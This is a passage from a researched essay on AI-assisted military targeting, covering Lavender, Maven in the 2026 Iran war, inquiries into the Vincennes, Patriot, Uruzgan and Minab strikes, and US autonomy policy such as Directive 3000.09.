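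This is strong evidence of demand for targets, and it fits what an intelligence officer said in the Ynetnews report: "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets." It is weaker evidence that AI met the demand. People decided to pursue junior militants and to bomb them at home, and those decisions also created thousands of possible targets. Lavender may have mattered most because it made such a policy practical, since analysts would otherwise have had to build a file on each junior militant by hand.

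Ben Daniel also points out that the law examines attacks one at a time, so a lawyer could find each strike defensible and still learn very little about the total number of deaths. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded more cautiously that Israel's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), a German news site's interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found Lavender violates the law of war. Any such finding depends heavily on how officers used the system, which the IDF disputes.

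### Maven in the war with Iran

In the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, officials were keen to discuss AI. US Central Command said its forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its commander said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and a spokesperson told Manson that AI tools helped generate "points of interest". The officials did not name the tools, but Manson learned separately that they were Maven and the language model Claude.

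Bateman and Manson (2026) write in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* that language models sped up the steps that lead to a decision but were not used to find targets in images. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among the 13,000 that US forces had struck by early April.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but people work in parallel. If 20 reviewers had shared the targets equally and worked all 24 hours without a break, each would have had 50 targets and about 29 minutes for each one.

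Even the 29-minute figure is only an average, and actual review times would have varied because planners prepare many targets, such as air bases and radar sites, years before a war. If 800 of the 1,000 were prepared targets that needed only a five-minute check, the 20 reviewers would have had about two hours for each of the other 200. If only 200 were prepared, they would have had about 35 minutes for each of the other 800. Central Command has not said how many of the targets were new.

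The total does not prove what AI can do. According to Danielsson and Ljungkvist, planners had listed about 900 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, long before language models. Manson also told Hendrix that the first day's figure was not necessarily due to AI. US forces had struck about 6,000 targets after ten days and 13,000 after 38, so the average fell from roughly 600 a day in the first ten days to 250 a day after that. The fall is consistent with starting from a long prepared list, but it could have other causes. Prepared targets can also be out of date, as the school in Minab was.

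Official vocabulary also makes it hard to judge what the software contributed. When American officers began helping Ukraine in 2022, they called the locations they passed on "points of information", to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Central Command's "points of interest" and Habsora's "suggestions" similarly imply that nothing is a target until a person decides it is, a distinction that is real only if the person examines the evidence first.

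Manson had unusually good access. Cukor spoke to her every Friday for a year, and the army gave her an unclassified demonstration of Maven. People who give a reporter that much time usually want their side told, but her reporting also includes things the Pentagon would not have publicised, such as a test in which an autonomous boat under tow accidentally switched on and threw the captain of the towing boat into the water. However, most of her detailed knowledge is of earlier years. Her count of the points at which humans take part in Maven's process dates from 2023 and 2024. For Iran, she says, the military would need to disclose how long each decision took and how many sources staff used to check each target. Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser who now studies AI professionally, admitted that he was not sure exactly how forces were using it in Iran.

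Manson also recalled a remark by Jim Mattis, a former defence secretary, that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. When she spoke to Hendrix in April, the United States had struck over 12,000 targets and had not achieved its stated aims. Lindsay's task force had the same problem on a much smaller scale. It carried out an impressive number of raids but had no way to tell whether they were working. Both cases weaken the fifth assumption, that faster decisions bring advantage. Speed helped these forces strike more targets, but that is an advantage only if the strikes serve the purpose of the war.

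### A platoon leader's mistake

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues from a soldier's experience for keeping people in charge. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and they hit the wrong position. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

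Ramos thinks AI might have prevented this by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out where they disagreed, but he wants it only to inform the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which, and Ramos argues that software cannot do this because it only compares patterns.

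His story is an odd choice for this argument, since a person made the decision and got it wrong. Ramos had several sources that agreed, normally a good reason for confidence, and he still hit his own side. The story makes a clearer case for better checking than for human judgement. One firefight also can't show that software will never be able to understand what is happening on a street, especially as language models improve.

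Ramos is more persuasive about responsibility. He told his commander immediately that the decision had been his, and 17 years later he can still say what he relied on and why he believed it. An officer who approved a name on a list after 20 seconds could also accept the blame, but would have very little reasoning to explain.

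## What investigations of failed strikes found

After mistakes deadlier than the one Ramos described in Khowst, armed forces and outside bodies appoint investigators, who can compare what people believed during an attack with records that nobody had time to study then. Four such cases involved people who relied on a machine or a database. An American cruiser shot down an airliner, missile batteries shot down friendly jets, a drone crew helped to destroy a civilian convoy, and a missile strike hit the school in Minab. Only the Minab strike happened after targeting offices began using AI. But the people who approved the earlier attacks, like an officer using Maven, had to decide whether second-hand information justified an attack.

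### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran used for both airliners and fighters. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

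Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, compared the Vincennes's data tapes with what the crew remembered. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably led the crew to distort what they read. They expected an attack and fitted new information to that expectation. An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The standard model of situational awareness starts with perception, but on the Vincennes the crew's existing beliefs seem to have changed what they perceived.

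The displays made this mistake easier to make. The large screens in the combat centre did not show altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive readings on a small display. A later explanation is that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant navy plane that was descending. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would then have been given the navy plane's.

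Supporters of automation have a good case here. A simple program could have compared two altitudes and displayed the word "climbing", and no expectation of an attack would have affected the result. But a climb does not prove that an aircraft is harmless, so someone would still have had to judge whether this one was a threat. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, decided that it was not.

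The Vincennes is clearer evidence against the fourth assumption, that a person who approves a strike controls it. Rogers had full power to refuse, but he wrongly believed the aircraft was a descending fighter. Hesitation had also proved deadly a year earlier, when the crew of the USS Stark failed to defend the ship against an Iraqi aircraft whose missiles killed 37 sailors.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

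During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made mistakes because their displays were wrong. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this category were too broad. They had to cover many kinds of missile, and a descending jet could also meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had poor access to units with a wider view of the sky. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the accidents, criticised training built on rehearsed drills, which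 gave crews little practice in recognising when the computer was wrong.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer displayed a ballistic missile that was not there. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), crews had begun keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When an officer ordered the launchers made ready, the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired.

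The accident casts doubt on the first assumption, that autonomy is a property of the machine and can be set to a level. The crew had left the mode unchanged but added a safeguard outside it, and an order that sounded like preparation removed that safeguard. Judging how much control people had that night requires knowing the mode, the state of the launchers and what the officer thought "ready" meant.

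A Defense Science Board task force explained in 2005 that the automatic procedures suited the war badly because the army had designed them for heavy missile attacks. In the first month, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, crews would have seen about 41 false missiles and nine real ones.

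The second assumption, that combat can be specified in advance, does not fully hold even in missile defence, because the criteria for identifying a threat must also account for everything else that will be in the sky. Patriot's criteria worked against missiles but failed to exclude friendly jets.

### The convoy in Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through the Afghan province of Uruzgan for more than three hours, so lack of time cannot explain the failed strike. A US special forces team was operating in the area, and intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack it.

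Imagery analysts in Florida watched the same video as the drone crew and reported in a chat that they saw children. The crew doubted this, and in the reports that reached the ground the children were described as "adolescents", whom the listeners considered old enough to fight. Crew members took it as a sign that the passengers were Taliban when they stopped to pray, and when the vehicles turned away from the special forces team, people decided that the convoy was trying to get around it. The ground commander approved an attack, and helicopters destroyed the convoy. The passengers were civilians, including women and children.

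Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US investigation, blamed the drone crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting. He also criticised command posts for failing to analyse the information and pass on the reasons for doubt. He did not trace the error to faulty equipment, and the cameras gave a good enough picture for the analysts to notice children.

This weakens the third assumption, that more data makes targeting more accurate. Three hours of video gave the crew more chances to discover their mistake, but also more events they could read as hostile. The commander on the ground approved the strike based on the crew's description of the convoy over the radio, much as Rogers had relied on his crew's description of the airliner.

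### How a school stayed on a target list

The school in Minab had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) reviewed showed that the site had clearly changed since then: the watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that this tool was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody changed its entry. A US official told the Associated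 Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, gave the building a code marking it as a military target and passed this information to Central Command. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, officers there reportedly used the data to create coordinates without checking that it was current.

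The platform on which staff develop targets displayed alerts telling them to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Analysts could not update everything before the war began. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets.

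Other checks might have caught the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that reviewers normally recheck such targets in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. But without older images beside the new ones, they would have had little reason to suspect that part of the base had become something else. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

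The no-strike list did not help either. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, which stopped its work on updating the list.

### The strike and the death toll

The war began on a school day, and the Associated Press reports that staff at the school learned at about 9:40 a.m. that bombs were falling on Tehran and started phoning parents to collect their children. Many families were still on their way when the missiles arrived.

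Accounts of the next few minutes conflict. Airwars (2026) collected statements that put the first missile at about 11:16 or 11:20. A teacher who survived said a second missile hit less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor described a longer gap, in which the principal moved pupils into the prayer room and phoned their parents before the second explosion killed most of those sheltering there. Just Security describes three missiles and puts the attack between 10:00 and 10:45.

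If the missiles arrived within a minute of each other, the attackers had probably planned them as one salvo, and nobody had a realistic chance to see the result of the first strike and stop the rest. A longer gap would raise the question of whether anyone reassessed the target.

The number of dead also varies by source. Iranian state media reported 168. In April the county prosecutor revised this to 156, including 120 pupils and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars, in an assessment updated in October, counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). CNN and The New Arab cite state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, apparently taking the total that others report to be the number of children.

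### Was AI to blame?

In March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans and old data. They said Minab was a fixed site, probably on a list the United States had built up over decades. AI mostly helps find moving or unknown targets. Albergotti argued that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than analysts. An internet search might have found the school. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting similarly told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

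Bloomberg's September report on the unreleased Pentagon review had a different emphasis. According to a summary of that report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in the review said that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Under pressure to supply enough targets for the first day, staff used Maven to cut the time spent preparing and checking target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

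Erfan writes for a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. The headline also goes further than the article, which lists AI as one cause among several. Anonymous officials can also have reasons to blame software or budget cuts. Albergotti's sources may have been biased too, since people who have worked with these systems may want to protect their reputation.

The reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. Software almost certainly did not create the false label, because the building had stopped being part of the base before Project Maven began in 2017. That supports Albergotti. But Maven could still have contributed by letting staff prepare more targets than they could check and giving them the impression that it was checking the data for them. Just Security had raised the related possibility that such a tool could have passed on the old classification while making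 it look freshly analysed.

If staff were reassured because Maven gave no warning, they made an error of omission. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may fairly describe what the company had agreed to supply. It also suggests that some users misunderstood what Maven did, and that nobody corrected them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires somebody who understands what the whole system can do.

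Palantir has since added a function that reviews old intelligence for inconsistencies. This suggests an automatic check was technically possible, though it might not have caught this error. Some targeting experts described an older idea to the Los Angeles Times, which is to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

The reported alerts complicate this remedy. If CNN's sources are right, software flagged the intelligence as old and commanders went ahead. Nobody has published how many targets carried such a warning. If most did, the warning would have done little to show which ones had changed. A message that a public map now showed the building as a school would have been much harder to dismiss.

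Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former director, put less emphasis on the software and told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In his view, the targeting profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. The teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm had also shrunk. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), Central Command has one full-time staff member doing this work, down from more than ten.

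### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

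The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, the Associated Press reports in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That conclusion does not establish that anyone knew children were inside. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the United States acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness", meaning that it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway. The mission considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target to be more than negligence.

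Just Security argued that the failure to verify the target probably broke the duty to take precautions, but that a mistake based on old records would fall well short of the intent that the International Criminal Court's statute requires. It argued that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. It described a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law as more realistic. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

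The later reports of bypassed alerts strengthen the mission's argument about recklessness, because they suggest that commanders knew the data was unreliable. They do not settle the question of intent, because commanders could have known that a file was old without knowing that the building was a school.

The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report but have not offered a public alternative. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had carried out the strike, and in July that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. According to Cohen, an officer from outside Central Command had submitted findings in April, and Central Command was still holding them in July. It had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned in interviews, though that information might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A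 US official said the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

In a letter from the Office of Rep. Crow on 8 October, members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had neither published its findings nor acknowledged responsibility. The letter also concerned a strike near Kuhestak on 1 September that killed five people at a wedding. The Washington Post had reported that American aircraft fired six weapons at a communications complex and that one missed. If that report is right, the Kuhestak strike went wrong because a weapon missed its target. A better guidance system would have made no difference at Minab, where the missiles hit what the planners had chosen.

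### Why approval did not prevent the mistakes

A person approved the attack in almost every case. The F/A-18 case may be an exception, because an officer ordered the launchers made ready and the system then fired automatically. In the other cases, people had the authority to refuse, and evidence that should have made them refuse existed somewhere in the organisation or its equipment.

| Attack | Time available | Evidence against attacking | Why it did not stop the attack |
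|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | Under four minutes | Aegis recorded a climb and a civilian code | Crew members reported a descending fighter |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About one minute | Other units had a wider view of the sky | The battery had poor communications with them |
| Uruzgan | More than three hours | Analysts saw children | The drone crew doubted the report and weakened it |
| Minab | Years for the records, at least a day for final review | An analyst's note and visible changes to the building | The note never reached the target database |

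More time would probably have helped the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery. It did not help in Uruzgan, and in Minab the error went uncorrected for about a decade. Extra time helps approvers only if they can get evidence that did not come through the same people or record.

Having many people involved in the Minab strike gave little protection against error, because their checks were not independent. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have revealed the basic error.

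Whether automation would have helped in these cases depends on where the mistake occurred, so they don't show that people are better judges than machines. Aegis had the correct altitude when the crew did not, and a link between two databases might have saved the children in Minab. But the Patriot computer was wrong, and a crew with more information might have overruled it.

The urgency also differed between these cases. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery believed that a weapon or an aircraft was about to attack them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. On the first day, there was a military reason to strike many sites before Iranian forces could disperse. But the school was a building that could not move, so very little would have been lost by waiting until someone had looked at a recent picture of it. The fifth assumption, that faster decisions bring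 advantage, is therefore much stronger for some targets than for others on the same list.

### Strikes that nobody investigates

Defenders of military AI can fairly reply that inquiries examine cases where something went wrong. If a display stops a crew from shooting down an airliner, or a pilot holds fire because software warns that a child has entered the blast area, no inquiry follows and there may be no record of the event. The Patriot inquiry was unusual in considering successes too. Its task force credited the batteries with defeating all nine of the missiles they engaged.

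Albergotti compares the problem to self-driving cars, where one terrible accident can end a company's programme even if its cars crash less often than human drivers do. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on having a crash rate, which people can calculate for cars by counting crashes and miles. Nobody outside the military has the equivalent figures for AI-assisted strikes. Albergotti accepts that automation could also produce deadly errors on a larger scale.

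Inquiries omit some failed strikes as well as successful ones. Investigators examined the Minab strike because it killed more than a hundred children in a building visible in public satellite images. A strike that kills three people in a house wrongly listed as a target may never be investigated, especially if the attackers record the dead as fighters. Hindsight also distorts the cases that are investigated. The analyst's note from 2019 looks decisive now, but it was one entry among a great many, and investigators knew which one to look for.

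For these reasons, four failed strikes cannot show whether AI makes mistakes more or less common. They can disprove claims that something always works, such as the claim that a human approver will always catch errors made by the machine or the organisation. They can also reveal a fault that probably affects other targets. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, so analysts may have recorded other changes that targeting staff never saw.

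Pentagon investigators could estimate how often target entries were out of date by randomly sampling 100 of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran and examining each as closely as the school, including those that drew no complaints. If five of the 100 entries were out of date, the best estimate for the whole campaign would be about 650. Investigators could also sample targets that staff rejected and count how often software prompted the rejection.

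## How armed forces and defence ministries have responded

The Pentagon has not published a sample of its targets, but outsiders can use its rules, strategies and budget requests to learn which of the five assumptions its leaders hold. Policies record what officials were willing to promise, but budgets are usually better evidence of their priorities, because officials could have spent the money on something else. Neither is good evidence of what staff do under pressure, and practice in Lindsay's task force often differed greatly from the written procedure.

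### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That same year, the Defense Science Board advised the department to stop using levels of autonomy. The directive's latest known revision took effect in January 2023.

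The directive classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

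The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials have defended this by arguing that the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the setting, and a ship's gun and a radar-seeking munition do call for different amounts. But without a definition, nobody outside the department can tell when it has broken the rule. The advocacy group ARI (2026) also complained to Congress that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote.

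Most new autonomous weapons have to pass two reviews:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check that the design allows for human judgement and that there is a plan for testing it.
2. Before forces receive the weapon, a similar group checks the results of realistic tests, the training of operators and the legal review.

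Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including supervised guns that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. It also incorporated the ethical principles that the Pentagon had adopted in February 2020, which say that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that staff can audit the data and methods behind a system, and "governable" means that they can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Four years later, Central Command was using AI in its targeting but could not yet meet the traceability principle. It had "no way of knowing" whether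 computer vision had found the target of a strike that killed a student in Iraq.

Officials often describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explained that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The revision kept this approach. Its definition of an autonomous weapon describes one that attacks with no human in the loop, and the directive's reviews are a way to get such a weapon approved.

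The directive also leaves out decision-support systems. A munition that selects a single tank by itself may need approval from three senior officials, twice, but software that proposes hundreds of targets a day doesn't need their approval, because a person is supposed to make each decision. The directive therefore relies on the fourth assumption, that a person who approves a strike controls it.

Some members of Congress want to close this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the software that links the steps of the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. But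 developers update such software constantly, and if every update needed a senior review, staff might have to keep using a version with known faults.

### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

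The memorandum endorses most of the five assumptions. It presents AI as a way to carry out "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" and to stay ahead of rivals who, it asserts, use AI with little regard for human oversight. It makes commanders accountable for what happens and requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That standard is reasonable for office software but less so for a missile, because the correction may come only after the missile has hit the wrong building.

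Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he warned that, among other dangers, an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident to get an ally to restrict American use of its bases or airspace (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

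Horowitz is probably right about faults that kill the user's own side. After the two Patriot accidents of 2003, crews and investigators had strong reason to find out what had gone wrong. The incentive to investigate is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians whom nobody identifies, as Lindsay found in Anbar.

A draft bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the "appropriate levels" phrase into law. The bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), still does not define the phrase, but it adds requirements that an inspector could check. Operators would need a way to stop an attack, systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The register could be especially useful because inquiries rarely cover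 near misses.

The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these systems in realistic conditions. The administration had just asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, according to a hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), so money was not scarce. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, but the budget request suggests that the administration gave independent testing a low priority.

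### The argument from speed and rivalry

The fifth assumption is that faster decisions bring an advantage and that rivals leave militaries no choice but to seek them. Hegseth made this assumption official policy in January 2026 with an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. The strategy treats military AI as a race in which moving too slowly is a greater risk than using systems that are imperfectly aligned with their users' intentions. In April he told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting cycles among the areas where AI brings an advantage (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

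The case for this is strongest in a war between large, modern forces. If hundreds of drones attack at once, the defender cannot give each one its own operator. Launchers move before a slow headquarters can react, and jamming cuts the link between a weapon and anyone who could approve its attack. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for tighter rules, accepts that AI processes information at a scale and speed no human team can match.

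Rival governments also have trouble verifying each other's limits on autonomy. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they can't show whether a munition waits for human approval, because that may depend on a software setting. A government that requires approval therefore has to rely on its rival's word that it does the same. If the rival is lying, the more careful country could lose the war and, with it, the ability to keep its rules.

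A simple game shows how this reasoning works. Two countries each choose whether to test their systems thoroughly or rush them into service. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the first country.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First country tests | 3 | 0 |
| First country rushes | 4 | 1 |

The first country gains a point by rushing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both rush and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually mean when they say that competition leaves no choice.

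The result depends on the payoff of 4 for rushing against a careful rival, which assumes that rushed systems work. If they shoot down friendly aircraft or waste missiles on the wrong buildings, that payoff may be only 2. A country that could see its rival testing would then do better to test as well, and it would rush only if it feared that the rival was about to. So the argument from rivalry depends on the evidence about accuracy and on how much each side can find out about the other.

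Speed is also limited because software does not shorten every step equally. If a strike needs 40 minutes of searching and planning and 20 minutes of checking, software that searches and plans ten times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 24. Making those steps a hundred times faster instead would save less than four minutes more. After that, a commander can save more time only by checking less, which is roughly what reportedly happened before the strike on Minab.

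Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. The commission is a bipartisan forum in the House of Representatives with no power to pass bills, so the hearing shows that critics have an audience in Congress, but not that the armed forces have changed their position.

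Governments also help to create the race they say they are reacting to. When the American government promises, in a memorandum, a "decisive and enduring" lead over every adversary, Chinese planners have good reason to treat it as a threat and speed up. American officials can then cite the Chinese programmes as proof that they were right to hurry. The rivalry is real, since both countries are buying such weapons, but each government has some influence over how fast the other moves.

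Hegseth's largest organisational step is a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. This is a separate argument for autonomy, and a good one, because it doesn't depend on making decisions faster.

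Hegseth named the project that is setting up the command after Agincourt, where English archers defeated a larger French army in 1415. As Vincent points out, France went on to win the war, so the name also illustrates Jim Mattis's point that "targetry" cannot replace strategy.

### Criticism from inside the Army

One of the most detailed criticisms of the emphasis on speed came from the US Army War College. In 2021 the Army's chief of staff set the goal of "decision dominance", which meant moving from the first sensor report to action faster than the enemy. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that the advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy rather than just deciding faster. An army that decides quickly can still repeat the same mistake.

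Pfaff supports military AI and spent four years observing the 18th Airborne Corps as it experimented with AI-enabled targeting. In the monograph, Pfaff repeats the figure of 20 people doing work that once took far more, but explains it differently from most of Maven's supporters. Pfaff thinks the software took over much of the sorting and matching, as well as speeding up the old process, and left staff to work out what the results meant and how much risk to accept.

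The monograph opens with an example of how this should work. Software flags a group of armoured vehicles as too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The staff take the time to consider whether the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as an air defence unit. They look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation or the other, and revise their view as reports come in.

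Pfaff decides which tasks to hand over to software by using a distinction between puzzles and mysteries, borrowed from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle's type, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends, may have no answer that anyone can confirm, even afterwards. The distinction is close to Suchman's point that some uncertainty in war is more than noise around a signal, although Pfaff is far more hopeful about what software can contribute.

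The distinction also affects how far people should trust the software. Staff can check a classifier's output against the picture and record how often it is right. They can't check a plan this way, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a false correlation. Staff then tend to judge the plan by whether it matches their own experience, which can reinforce mistaken beliefs, such as the Uruzgan drone crew's belief that the convoy was hostile.

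Pfaff therefore proposes to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits the fighting around it, using three kinds of measure:

- Representation: does the system make the situation easier to understand?
- Inference: does it help staff form plausible explanations and compare them?
- Adaptation: do decisions improve over time because the results come back to the people who made them?

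Lindsay's task force would have failed the measure of adaptation because it kept no usable record of whether its raids caught the right people. Following the same idea, Pfaff advises designers to make uncertainty visible, preserve the commander's judgement and ensure that staff learn how earlier decisions turned out.

The evidence behind this advice is thin in places. Much of the account of the corps relies on Pfaff's own observation and on an unpublished monograph by Joseph O'Callaghan. Pfaff calls the older way of working described in the monograph "an intentional straw man", meant as a baseline, so comparisons with it can't show how much AI improved anything. The opening example is hypothetical, and the views are Pfaff's own, not Army policy.

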